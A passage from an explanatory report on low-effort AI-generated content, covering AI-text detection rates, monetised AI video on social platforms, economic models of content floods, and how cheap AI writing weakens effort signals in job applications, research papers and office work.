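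Such imitation could hide only modest growth in Graphite's data. Its three detectors had an average false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent. At that rate, if they catch 99 per cent of AI articles, a measured AI share of 50 per cent means a true share of about 50 per cent. If every AI publisher switched to imitation and the detectors caught only 90 per cent, the same measurement would mean a true share of 55 per cent. Other methods, such as heavy rewriting by hand, might hide more, but Epoch AI did not test them.

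Text from a stronger model isn't always harder to detect. In Dolezal and colleagues' tests, Pangram caught text from GPT-4o but missed text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two much weaker models that continue a text instead of answering requests. Stronger models can imitate a writer more convincingly, but only if someone wants them to and supplies samples of that writer's work. The AI text that takes the least effort to make is therefore still the easiest to detect, unless writing tools start to imitate their users automatically. The strongest models of late 2026 were released too late to be included in either test.

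### AI-written text that isn't slop

None of these shares measures slop, because a flagged page may have had a careful author. Someone who writes in a second language and uses a model to rewrite their text may count the same as someone who publishes a hundred articles unread. Pew deliberately set its cut-off to include edited pages, and Dolezal and colleagues' 35 per cent includes AI-assisted ones. Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9 per cent of Graphite's articles, so light editing may be uncommon there. Careless, empty writing also counts as human if a person wrote it without AI.

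Dolezal and colleagues tested directly whether pages were worse in months with more AI text. To measure accuracy, they had a model pick out up to five checkable claims per page and 50 people look for evidence for or against them. False claims were no more common in months with more AI text, although 75 per cent of the Americans they surveyed believed that AI was making false information more frequent. But each person checked only five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month, and could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors.

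They also found no sign that pages were becoming more padded. They measured padding by how far a computer can compress the text, which detects repeated strings of letters but not repeated ideas. Slides that rephrase the same few sentences, like those the science teacher complained about, could pass this test. They found no significant loss of variety in style either, which they measured from overlaps between three-character sequences.

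The content did become more alike. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between two AI pages was 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for pages without AI. Two random pages of either kind still have little in common. AI pages were also more cheerful, with an average positivity score of 0.70 against 0.34. Some of this may reflect who uses AI, since marketing pages resemble each other and sound cheerful whether or not AI writes them.

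A bad page wastes people's time only if they open it. Graphite found that AI articles mostly don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. It suspects that they get fewer readers than human-written articles, though it didn't measure traffic. Many may have few readers, like the self-published books that have hardly any ratings.

The browser extensions come closer to measuring the burden on readers, because they count posts that appeared on someone's screen. But a flagged post may still go unread. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg that his detection tool saves him time because he "won't even open" the posts it flags. People without such a tool have to judge for themselves, although LinkedIn now lets them report posts that seem like slop, according to Fortune (2026).

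## Social feeds and video that pay for views

A video feed starts the next clip automatically, whereas people choose whether to open a written post. If they keep watching, the platform may pay whoever made the clip. The maker of a generated video can therefore earn money if enough viewers don't swipe past it, without an editor, buyer or maintainer having to accept the work.

### A kitten in a pond of gummy bears

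Mark Lawrence Garilao, a 21-year-old student from the Philippines, makes cartoon videos about a ginger kitten and its father. He uses ChatGPT for the dialogue, a video generator called Kling AI for the animation, and another app for editing. Each video takes him one to two hours, and he posts one or two a day. One, in which the kitten swims in a pond of gummy bears, got almost 2 million views. He earns about 9,000 dollars a month, according to ITC.ua, which is 150 to 300 dollars a video and at least 75 dollars an hour, before the cost of the tools. Garilao called the work creative and fun in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, republished by MPR News (2025). A critic in the same report said such a video exists "purely to be engaged with".

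Platforms earn most of their money from adverts and share some of it with the people who post. YouTube gives makers of long videos 55 per cent of the net advertising revenue, according to *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026). In August 2026, TikTok's reward programme was open to accounts with at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Outside companies also pay for views. *Can You Get Rich Quick Off A.I. Slop?* (Whang, 2026) describes one, Affiliate Network, that asked people to open anonymous accounts and post AI videos every day, and offered about 2 dollars per thousand views.

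At that rate, someone who values an hour at 20 dollars needs 15,000 views to justify a video that takes 90 minutes. If a template cuts the work to five minutes, about 830 views are enough. The submission rule applies here with views in place of acceptance, and it favours people who post often and hope that one video goes viral.

A few other makers have described their earnings. One in Arizona, whose AI-generated kangaroo at an airport went viral, said he had made $15,000 in commissions in three months, according to a Washington Post report that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Another, known as Skilaw, lost his job and was living off his videos within a year, Creator Handbook reports. He depends on adverts because sponsorships and speaking appearances are hard to sell for a channel without a real person. These are the makers' own accounts, and people who earned nothing are less likely to give interviews.

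Reports of much larger earnings rely on estimates. The *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, an online video editing company, put the income of the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost at 4.25 million dollars a year. The channel shows a realistic monkey in human situations, often with nearly identical plots. Kapwing took the figure from Social Blade, which estimates income from view counts, and didn't know whether the channel earned any advertising money. The channel had 2.07 billion views, so the estimate amounts to about 2 dollars per thousand views. One well-known TikTok creator reported earning only 2.5 cents per thousand views from that platform's old creator fund. At that rate, Bandar Apna Dost's views would have earned about 52,000 dollars.

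### Selling the method

Some people also earn money by teaching others. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers in Australia, interviewed Xiaonan, who took up AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He runs six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers, and said he earned over $5,500 from TikTok in one month. He and two partners also sell classes. For a fee, members of his chat group get his best prompts, headlines and hashtags, along with tricks for avoiding the platforms' rules.

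Many of his students are housewives, unemployed people and college students. Other makers told Tang and Wikström that they also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street. A stay-at-home mother said the work was more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food. It costs almost nothing, and she can do it on her phone at any hour.

One popular method is to reuse a successful clip from Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, by muting it and adding AI narration in French, Indonesian or Swedish. Some people run dozens of accounts aimed at different countries, which they call an "account matrix". The dubbing is clumsy, but many of these clips get hundreds of thousands of views.

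Teaching people to make videos is a safer business than making them, because the teacher keeps the fee even if the students' videos fail, as most probably do. Zou and Xu cite a 2018 analysis of YouTube in which the top 3 per cent of channels took more than 85 per cent of views, and about 96.5 per cent of those seeking advertising income could not have earned enough from it to reach the American poverty line. AI-generated video has made it cheaper to compete for views without increasing the total number of views.

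### Judging videos by showing them to people

A recommendation system cannot directly measure how good a video is, so it records whether people watch to the end, like it or share it. Zou and Xu, one of whom has run a video production team for over ten years, believe platforms first show a new video to perhaps 100 people and, if it does better on these measures than similar videos, show it to 500, then 2,500, and so on.

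This worked reasonably well when videos were hard to make, because the difficulty kept most people out. Zou's team used to need five days to make a five-minute animated science video. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and people began asking it to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. The team can now make three to five videos a day with Zou checking each one. Zou says they could make twenty if they only wanted the videos to look good, so anyone willing to skip the checking can post at least four times as many.

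Suppose that 5 per cent of new videos are good, and that a trial promotes 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the mediocre ones. Out of 10,000 new videos, the trial promotes 450 good ones and 950 mediocre ones, so about a third of the promoted videos are good. If mass production reduces the share of good videos to 0.05 per cent, the trial promotes only 4 or 5 good videos out of 10,000, along with about 1,000 mediocre ones.

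Zou and Xu use this example to show that even accurate trials fail when good videos are rare, but the example covers only one round. If each video had to pass three such trials with independent errors, about 4 good and 10 mediocre videos would survive, which is almost as good a mix as one round gave before the flood.

The greater problem is that each trial uses up people's time. If the platform has T trial views to give each day and N new videos arrive, each video gets T/N views. If ten times as many videos arrive, the platform can either show each one to a tenth as many people, which makes the results depend much more on luck, or keep the trials the same size and use ten times as much of its users' time on untested videos. If untested videos used to take up 10 per cent of users' viewing time, they would now take up all of it.

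Zou and Xu simulated three rounds with a fixed number of trial views. Almost all the videos that reached the largest audience were good until the number of new videos had tripled. At ten times the original number, only about 12 per cent were good, and at a hundred times, 0.1 per cent. If the number of good videos also grew a hundredfold, the share was still only about 10 per cent. The good share fell fastest when the added videos were designed to pass the trials, for example with a striking first three seconds. Tripling the number of videos then cut it to 7 per cent.

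These percentages come from assumed numbers. Changing one assumption at a time moved the point where good videos became a minority to between three and forty times the original volume. A real platform also has data on how a channel's earlier videos did, and it can automatically reject the worst uploads before anyone sees them. Zou and Xu accept that machines can block garbage but doubt they can pick out the best of many competent videos. They suggest giving more attention to trusted human curators, though a curator's time is limited too.

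### What one more video costs everyone else

TikTok's old creator fund shows one way that videos can reduce each other's earnings. In 2020 TikTok set aside a fixed 200 million dollars for American creators and divided it among them according to views. As more people joined, the creator mentioned earlier saw his pay per thousand views fall from about 5 cents to 2.5, which could happen without anyone making worse videos.

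The same thing can happen to attention. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, assumes that n viewers interested in a subject and m videos about it produce

total likes = n^α m^(1−α),

where α is between 0 and 1. More videos mean more likes, but each addition helps less because viewers have limited time. The videos share the likes equally, so each gets (n/m)^α. One more video, however, raises the total by only about (1−α)(n/m)^α. The rest of its likes would otherwise have gone to other videos.

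With 10,000 viewers and α = ½, the formula gives these figures:

| Videos | Total likes | Likes per video | Likes that one more video adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Suppose each like is worth $1 and a video costs $4 to make. People will keep adding videos until there are 625, because up to that point each one earns more than it costs. The likes are then worth $2,500 in total, which is also what the videos cost to make. With only 156 videos, the likes would be worth about $625 more than the videos cost. But people have no reason to stop at 156, because each maker counts the likes their own video receives and ignores the likes it takes from others.

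In Chaimanowong's full model, each creator posts at most one item, either a handmade one that matches the creator's own taste or a free AI one whose subject the generator picks at random from those it tends to produce. The platform cannot tell which is which, and viewers like both equally. Without intervention, most creators use AI, some subjects get far too many items and others too few, and total engagement falls. A more realistic generator would not help in this model, because engagement falls due to a mismatch between the subjects of AI items and what viewers want, not poor quality. Chaimanowong proposes extra payments that depend on the content and on how much similar content there is, so the platform doesn't need an AI detector.

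Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, include the viewer's search costs directly. In their model, someone who pays price p for an item of quality q gets a benefit of

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD),

where θ is how much that person cares about quality and D is the total amount of AI content. The last term is the cost of searching through it, with β measuring how much this bothers people and η how quickly the content gets in their way. Everyone pays it, including those who watch only human work. If β is low, more AI content always makes people better off overall, because it lowers prices. If β is high, total welfare eventually falls as AI content increases. Zhang and Zhang therefore suggest taxing its volume.

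Whether AI content does harm in this model depends largely on β, which nobody has measured. Zhang and Zhang also simulated 50 creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers, but they chose settings in which some human creators would survive and others would not, so the result isn't evidence that some would survive. The search cost in the model depends on the amount of AI content, not its quality, so a better generator makes each item more enjoyable without making the good ones easier to find.

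Viewers can also protect quality by being selective, if it is worth their while. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, assume that creators get the same pay per view for high- and low-effort work. Viewers have time for only a fraction σ of the m items on offer. They can watch whatever comes, or pay a cost c to look for good items, each of which is worth g more to them than a poor one. High-effort work can survive only if

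mσ(1 − σ)g > c.

With 20 items, time for half of them and a quality gap of 1, the left side is 5. If the search cost is 10, people stop looking, and nobody has a reason to put in effort. With a gap of 3 and a search cost of 2, the left side is 15 and good work can survive. A better video model could shift the balance either way. If it improves low-effort videos, the gap narrows, which helps viewers but hurts people who put in more effort. If it only makes poor videos look better without improving them, searching becomes harder and viewers gain nothing.

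All four are mathematical models or simulations, not measurements of a real feed. They show how a flood of videos could do harm even if no single video is offensive or false, but not how much harm it has done.

### Viewers who can't get away, and viewers who stay

Few studies have measured what feeds contain, and those studies are small. In October 2025 Kapwing opened a new YouTube account, scrolled through 500 Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos), and counted 104 as AI-generated. This was one account with no viewing history, so its feed may not resemble what regular users see.

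In 30 of the 516 Reddit posts that Li and Banks studied, people complained that the platform had taken away their control, for instance because autoplay resumed by itself. Some had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, but the videos kept coming back. In 19 posts, people suspected that the likes came from bots. In 92, they objected to what the videos showed, such as distressed puppies on train tracks or kittens in a blender, and one person wondered why the black cat was always the villain.

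Some viewers enjoyed the same sort of thing. One said they "ironically never skipped" such videos, and another's favourite kind showed people falling off a cliffside thrill ride. The posts end in October 2025 and come from people who chose to discuss "AI slop", so we can't tell from the numbers how common either attitude is. But the audience is clearly large. A one-minute story about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat had 186.5 million views.

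A popular AI video can be entertainment for some viewers and slop for others. It isn't slop for someone who wants a silly story about cats, because they have nothing to check and lose no time. But the feed also delivers it to people who didn't want it, and they have to recognise it, skip it and try to stop the next one. It is also slop to anyone who has to work out whether it is real. Harwell (2025) reports in *Making cash off ‘AI slop’* that Luis Talavera, a loan officer in Idaho, posted 91 AI videos in two weeks, mostly fake street interviews and jokes, and that some of his followers asked in the comments whether the scenes were real.

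View counts do not distinguish people who enjoy AI videos from people who watch because they are appalled, and angry comments also count as engagement. Jagjit Chawla, a vice president at Facebook, said in 2025 that its system treats AI videos like any others and shows people more of what they respond to. This is fair to people who enjoy the videos, but it treats some complaints as signs of interest.

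### Rules against slop and tools for making it

YouTube has mostly tried to stop paying for slop. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content", and the renamed rule explicitly covered mass-produced content. In January 2026 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made "managing AI slop" a priority in his annual letter, *From the CEO* (YouTube, 2026). Advertisers had threatened to withdraw their money unless YouTube cleaned up the platform, according to Tubefilter (2026).

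That month YouTube removed 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels on Kapwing's list. Digiday reports that they had 35 million subscribers and estimated earnings of 9.7 million dollars. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had 4.7 billion views. Kapwing had found 278 channels that posted nothing but slop, with about 63 billion views between them, according to The Hans India's *AI ‘Slop’ Channels Thrive on YouTube Despite Crackdown*. The removed channels had about 7 per cent as many views. At the end of January, Tubefilter still found several slop channels among the 50 most popular in the world.

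In March YouTube stopped paying for shocking videos of young people or animals in gory distress, a category that includes some of the clips Reddit users had complained about. In July it split its rule on inauthentic content into more specific ones. A channel can't earn advertising money if its videos seem interchangeable, if it relies on shock or emotional manipulation, or if an AI "doctor" or "lawyer" gives advice. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), the July rules only describe existing ones more clearly.

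The rules are hard to enforce because people upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day. Watching 30 seconds of each would take about 21,000 people eight hours. Reviewers instead look at a channel's main theme and its newest and most-watched videos. This makes more sense for one large channel than for an account matrix, whose owner can lose one account and keep posting from the rest. YouTube forbids opening new channels to get around a penalty, but the Washington Post found that makers on the big platforms did so easily, according to Slashdot's *Making Cash Off 'AI Slop'*. Constantin reports that enforcement also hit people who make their own videos but never show their faces.

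Withholding money is still promising in theory. In Chujyo and colleagues' model, low-effort work prevails among passive viewers because it gets the same views and pay as high-effort work. If the platform paid only for high-effort work, such work would be worth making whenever the income exceeded the cost, even if no viewer was selective. But the platform would have to recognise effort, and it cannot stop payments from outside. Makers whom Affiliate Network pays for views, or who sell tutorials, lose little when YouTube withholds payment.

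Constantin reports that YouTube was also testing surveys that ask viewers about slop. The answers could show, for example, whether people regretted watching a video, which watch time does not measure. In November 2026 YouTube still had no setting for blocking AI videos. The only workarounds Oisin (2026) suggests in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* are paying for a subscription to avoid AI adverts and spending less time on Shorts.

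Li and Banks report that Pinterest introduced tools for filtering out generated content, TikTok extended its automatic labels for AI content, and Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" tracks, which they describe as AI-generated. But TikTok, YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, require a label only if a video is realistic enough to deceive someone, so a cartoon cat with human hands needs none, however little work went into it. LinkedIn relies partly on members to report slop.

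The same companies also encourage people to generate more. Google put its video generator Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts to make creation more "effortless", and Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI videos. Tang and Wikström note that TikTok advises creators to keep posting fresh content that "doesn't require a big production budget". In the letter where he promised to manage slop, Mohan wrote that more than a million channels a day had used YouTube's AI creation tools in December. That number includes careful users, and he did not say how many of their videos broke the rules. A platform can promote a tool and penalise its misuse without contradicting itself, but making tools easier to use gives reviewers more videos to sort.

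### Odd by accident, odd on purpose

Nobody seems to have counted how many videos contain fused limbs or misspelt signs each year. Better generators make fewer of these mistakes, and Li and Banks expect complaints about them to fade. Mohan wrote in January 2026 that it was becoming harder to tell what was real. The explainer videos that spread that autumn look smooth because a program draws every frame, and they have no extra fingers that would reveal them as AI-generated.

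But much of the strangeness was deliberate. Whang found that successful viral videos tended to have quick cuts, an opening hook and little coherence. One maker invented characters so stupid that viewers would laugh in disbelief that they existed. A better model would draw such a character more convincingly, but it wouldn't discourage anyone from requesting one. As long as absurdity holds viewers' attention, people will probably keep making absurd clips, with fewer visual errors such as malformed hands.

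Smoother videos may burden viewers more because their mistakes are harder to spot. Viewers can see within a second that a car with a leg is absurd, which lets some dismiss it and others enjoy it. To find the mistake in a well-animated explanation of a medical treatment, they must already know the subject or have the patience to look it up.

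## Cover letters, research papers and office reports

Employers, journal editors and managers often judge writing by how much work seems to have gone into it, as viewers may do with an explanation they cannot check. A cover letter that discusses the job in detail suggests that the applicant has read the advert and knows the work. Such writing is an effort signal, meaning that people read it as evidence of ability or care because it used to take a lot of work to produce.

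For this to work, the effort required has to be lower for able people than for the rest. Suppose 100 programmers apply for a job and 20 of them are able. An able programmer quickly sees what the work involves, so writing a letter tailored to the job takes them $4 worth of time. It takes anyone else $12 worth. Employers like tailored letters, so sending one improves an applicant's prospects by $8. The 20 able programmers therefore write one, and the other 80 send a standard letter. An employer who picks at random from the tailored letters always gets an able programmer.

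If a language model cuts the cost to 10 cents for everyone, all 100 applicants send a tailored letter, and an employer who picks one at random gets an able programmer only one time in five. Even a tool that only halved the costs, to 2 and 6 dollars, would make the letter worthwhile for everyone. Once employers notice that tailored letters no longer identify able programmers, they stop favouring them, and the able programmers lose their advantage although they write as well as before. Employers would also learn nothing from letters that took hard work if they cost every applicant the same 4 dollars.

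### Letters that took a minute and a half

The economist Michael Spence set out this theory in 1973, and Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested it on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers from all over the world apply with a price and a short letter. The data, from January 2021 to July 2024, covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars. A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the worker had understood and responded to the particular job. Letters that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier application got no points for tailoring.

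| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a clearly better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each three points of letter score | 5 percentage points | None |

A "clearly better" letter here is one that scores one standard deviation above another. Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation was about three points. The second column covers jobs posted after late March 2024, except for the number of applications.

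Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to pay more for a worker who sent a tailored letter. The site recorded how long each worker took between opening a job advert and applying. A given worker wrote higher-scoring letters when they took longer, and workers who took longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers took only about a minute and a half on average, so a tool that saved a minute or two was enough to make a tailored letter a less reliable sign of effort.

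In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that wrote their cover letters. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average. By 2024 a high score no longer predicted a good result, but time spent on the application still did, almost as well as before. Employers could no longer use the letters to recognise careful workers, who were still better at the job.

These comparisons don't show whether weaker programmers got more of the work, and demand for coding may have changed for other reasons. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers learned nothing from letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers have little besides price to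 judge them by. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, which left employers about as well off as before despite the weaker work. The combined loss to workers and employers was only 1 per cent.

The simulation probably overstates the shift, because real employers still gave some weight to letters in 2024 and could look for other evidence. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers on the same site did this. In the months after the letter-writing button appeared, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent, while the correlation between the worker's reputation score and a reply rose by 22 per cent. That score reflects past work on the site, so a newcomer cannot have a good one. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall rates of hiring and job completion, but their data end five months after the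 launch, and the same number of jobs could have gone to different people.

Employers couldn't tell which tailored letters came from the button, so those written without it lost value too. Most people who used the button sent the result with little or no editing. When the same worker edited for longer, their chance of an offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two thirds of the average chance for such letters. Yet in Galdin and Silbert's data, letters that people spent longer on after using the button scored lower for tailoring, so the extra time apparently helped in some way that the score didn't measure.

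### Complex prose and weaker papers

Language models also made it easier for scientists to write well. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They used a detector to look for signs of a language model in each abstract, and counted an author as a user from their first flagged abstract onwards.

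Researchers who started using a model posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, than similar researchers who did not. The increase was 53 per cent on the biology archive bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Researchers with Asian names working in Asia had the largest increase, up to 89 per cent, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time. The true effect of the tools may be smaller, because someone having a productive year has more abstracts for the detector to flag and so may be more likely to be counted as a user.

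Kusumegi and colleagues then measured how complex the writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, showed the same reversal. Complexity may partly reflect how much of the model's text the author left unedited, though the study did not test this.

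Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak science. But their evidence comes from the reviewers' own judgements, so on average the disguise can't have worked very well. Reviewers still had to spend more time, because they could no longer use the writing as a first clue and had to examine the research itself. This fits the second possible outcome, low effort in a more polished form, though the models involved are now several generations old.

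Survey papers are especially easy to generate because they summarise the work in a field and don't need new results. According to *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025), many suspected AI surveys have disordered outlines and faulty references, and they repeat each other in nearly identical phrases. A researcher looking for an introduction to the field has to open several to find out that they offer the same thing.

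### 1,665 papers for a conference that used to get 800

By 2026 models could do much more than improve the wording. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference on the mathematics of what computers can do. The committee that chooses its papers says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Someone may therefore submit a significant result without being able to explain why it matters.

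The two previous STOC conferences received about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. Submissions to other conferences rose too, by 50 per cent in a year at SODA, another theory conference, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR.

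STOC's committee describes its new rules as experiments. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, and all authors must be human. The papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Within two weeks of the deadline, authors must also supply a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties.

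According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a model may help prepare the slides, but an author must give the talk and be visible in the video. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be lower than 1,665.

The video makes effort a useful signal again because it takes less time for authors who understand their proof. They can explain it to a camera in an afternoon, while authors who don't understand it must first study it, as the committee wanted, which may take weeks. Checking is relatively quick. Watching all 1,665 videos once, at 25 minutes each, would take the committee about 700 hours, or seven hours per member.

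Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, approves of the friction added by requiring a filmed talk. A fake video of an author giving the talk would be too expensive for now, and viewers could probably tell if someone was reading an AI script. But the post warns that reviewers might mark down non-native English speakers. Many of them had benefited most from language models, and a filmed talk brings back some of their disadvantage.

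### Truth, importance or understanding?

Errors are not the committee's main complaint about the new papers. Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof step by step if a person or a model writes it in a formal language, and STOC's reviewers may use AI to look for errors in ordinary proofs. It is therefore becoming easier to establish whether a result in this field is true. This is much less the case for an experiment in biology, because no program can confirm that the measurements took place.

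The importance of a result has become harder to judge. Solving a problem that people had failed to solve for years used to be an effort signal as well, because it showed that the problem was hard and the author was good. If a model can solve such a problem overnight, the solution is not reliable evidence of either. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the findings of 32 mathematicians who met in October, therefore recommends giving less credit for being the first to prove something, particularly when AI tools could supply the argument with little work, and more credit for good questions, simpler explanations and turning verified AI proofs into something people can read.

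A correct theorem is useful even if its author cannot explain it, because other researchers can build on it and ask a model to explain the proof. But each reader then has to do work that the author could have done once for everyone. If 50 people each spend four hours working out what a paper means, and its author could have written a clear account in 20 hours, the field has wasted 180 hours. The paper is like the engineer's accurate but unread report about the payment system, but it has more readers.

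Understanding is probably the scarcest of the three, because it takes people's time and they need to understand work to judge its importance. STOC's call for papers reflects this by giving substantial weight to clear explanation and allowing the committee to reject a paper without full review if its first 10 to 12 pages don't make the main ideas clear.

### Counting at most three papers

The reward for publishing many papers comes largely from the committees that hire and promote researchers. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want departments to consider at most three of each candidate's works from July 2026 or later, along with any number of earlier ones. Candidates would choose the three, and departments would test candidates' understanding of them more thoroughly than before, for example by asking for a blackboard talk.

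Similar limits already exist in parts of Europe. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, writes that every hiring committee she has served on asked candidates for three papers, and that the German and Dutch research funders consider only a few publications. A candidate for such a job has no reason to care about a fourth paper. But the practice is far from universal, and only one or two of the jobs she applied for used it.

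The limit weakens the reward for volume but doesn't remove it, because the best few of a larger number tend to be better, as with the books on Amazon. If the quality of someone's papers varies randomly along a bell curve, the best three of five will average about 0.6 standard deviations above that person's mean, and the best three of 30 about 1.7. Still, someone with 30 generated papers has to read them to find the best three, and then answer questions about them. Much of the effect of the faculty's proposal therefore comes from its second part.

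### Workslop

Offices have no public list of submissions, so most evidence about them comes from surveys. In August and September 2025 BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. They used the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40 per cent of respondents had received some in the past month. Each case took about two hours to deal with, at a monthly cost of 186 dollars per employee, or 9 million dollars a year for a company with 10,000 people.

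The last two figures agree only if the 186 dollars applies to the 40 per cent who had received workslop. Spread over all employees, it comes to about 74 dollars a month. These costs are harder to reconcile with respondents' estimate that 15.4 per cent of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. If an hour of their time costs 40 dollars, 186 dollars covers two or three cases a month. At 15.4 per cent, they would be receiving only about 15 pieces of work a month, counting every email and slide deck. People probably remembered their worst cases when they estimated the time.

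Recipients also had to guess whether AI had written something, so some of what they reported may have been bad work done without AI. The survey has no figure for the hours that empty memos wasted before ChatGPT. BetterUp also has an interest in reporting a large number, since its summary of the results recommends its own services. The survey is good evidence that many people recognise the problem, but its estimate of the cost is weak.

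A later survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), is more informative about what bothers people because it reports their comments and not just their guesses at lost hours. Of about 990 respondents, 187 (18.9 per cent) described AI work that left the recipient to verify claims, shorten the text or redo the job. In another count, 149 people complained about output that nobody had reviewed, or about stock phrases and formatting that suggested nobody had. One respondent hated receiving documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, which felt like "subcontracting the work to ME". These are still recipients' own accounts, and nobody examined the documents.

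One experiment avoids some of these problems, though it measures trust rather than wasted time. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on research led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted it 68 per cent of the time if the employee had not used AI, and 24 per cent if the employee had. Their distrust may be reasonable for the average report, but it penalises people who used AI and checked every line, and gives them a reason not to disclose it.

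None of this research followed the same offices while models improved, so it cannot show whether workslop has become rarer. Better models should make fewer factual errors, but many complaints are about length, missing context and a sender who hasn't read the document.

### Caps, fees, interviews and names

In the example of the 100 programmers, a cap on applications would make people choose where to apply, though it would not change who can write a good letter. Someone limited to six applications a month will probably pick the jobs that suit them. A cap has little effect if few people reach it, as with Amazon's limit of two new titles a week. STOC's limit of five papers may be similar, since most authors would never have submitted more. The blog post on the rules raises concerns about the people it does affect, such as students whose supervisor has already used up the five places.

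A flat fee cannot separate the programmers. Once a tailored letter costs each of them 10 cents and is worth 8 dollars to each, they would all pay a 5-dollar fee and all refuse a 10-dollar one. Fees work better where the receiver checks each item, as in the earlier example of a 10-dollar fee on security reports.

Freelancer.com limits monthly applications and charges a small fee to raise the limit. Cui and colleagues report that members could make 6 applications a month for free, 50 for 4.99 dollars or 100 for 8.95 dollars. The last plan comes to 9 cents per application. With 63 applicants per job and an average winning price of 108 dollars, an application brings in up to 1.70 dollars on average, so a 9-cent fee is no obstacle to applying. The 100-application plan also included the button for generating letters.

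Interviews, like STOC's videos, take less effort for people who know their subject, but they take up the interviewer's time. Fifteen minutes with each of 63 applicants adds up to almost 16 hours, which is far too long for a 108-dollar job but reasonable for a professorship that may last 30 years. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could instead hire people briefly and see how they do. Fortnow considers letting an AI system conduct first interviews, though he suspects that university departments would feel uneasy about it.

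Making a named person responsible takes the receiver almost no effort, and it works best where people will deal with each other again. One office worker wrote of being "on guard for any future work" from a colleague who had sent unreviewed text. A researcher who does the same in a small field risks the same reaction. Disclosing AI use is a weaker measure because it shows which tool someone used, not whether they checked the result. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what STOC's reviewers should do with the information, since authors are responsible for errors in any case.

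Relying on reputation also favors people who already have a good one. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing will judge it by the author's university, which would undo some of the help language models have given outsiders. The computer vision conference CVPR has gone further by tying the number of papers people may submit to their publication records. Each person may submit up to 25 papers, but from 2027 only one of them may come from a team in which nobody has the publications needed to serve as a reviewer.

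## Generated changes to open-source code

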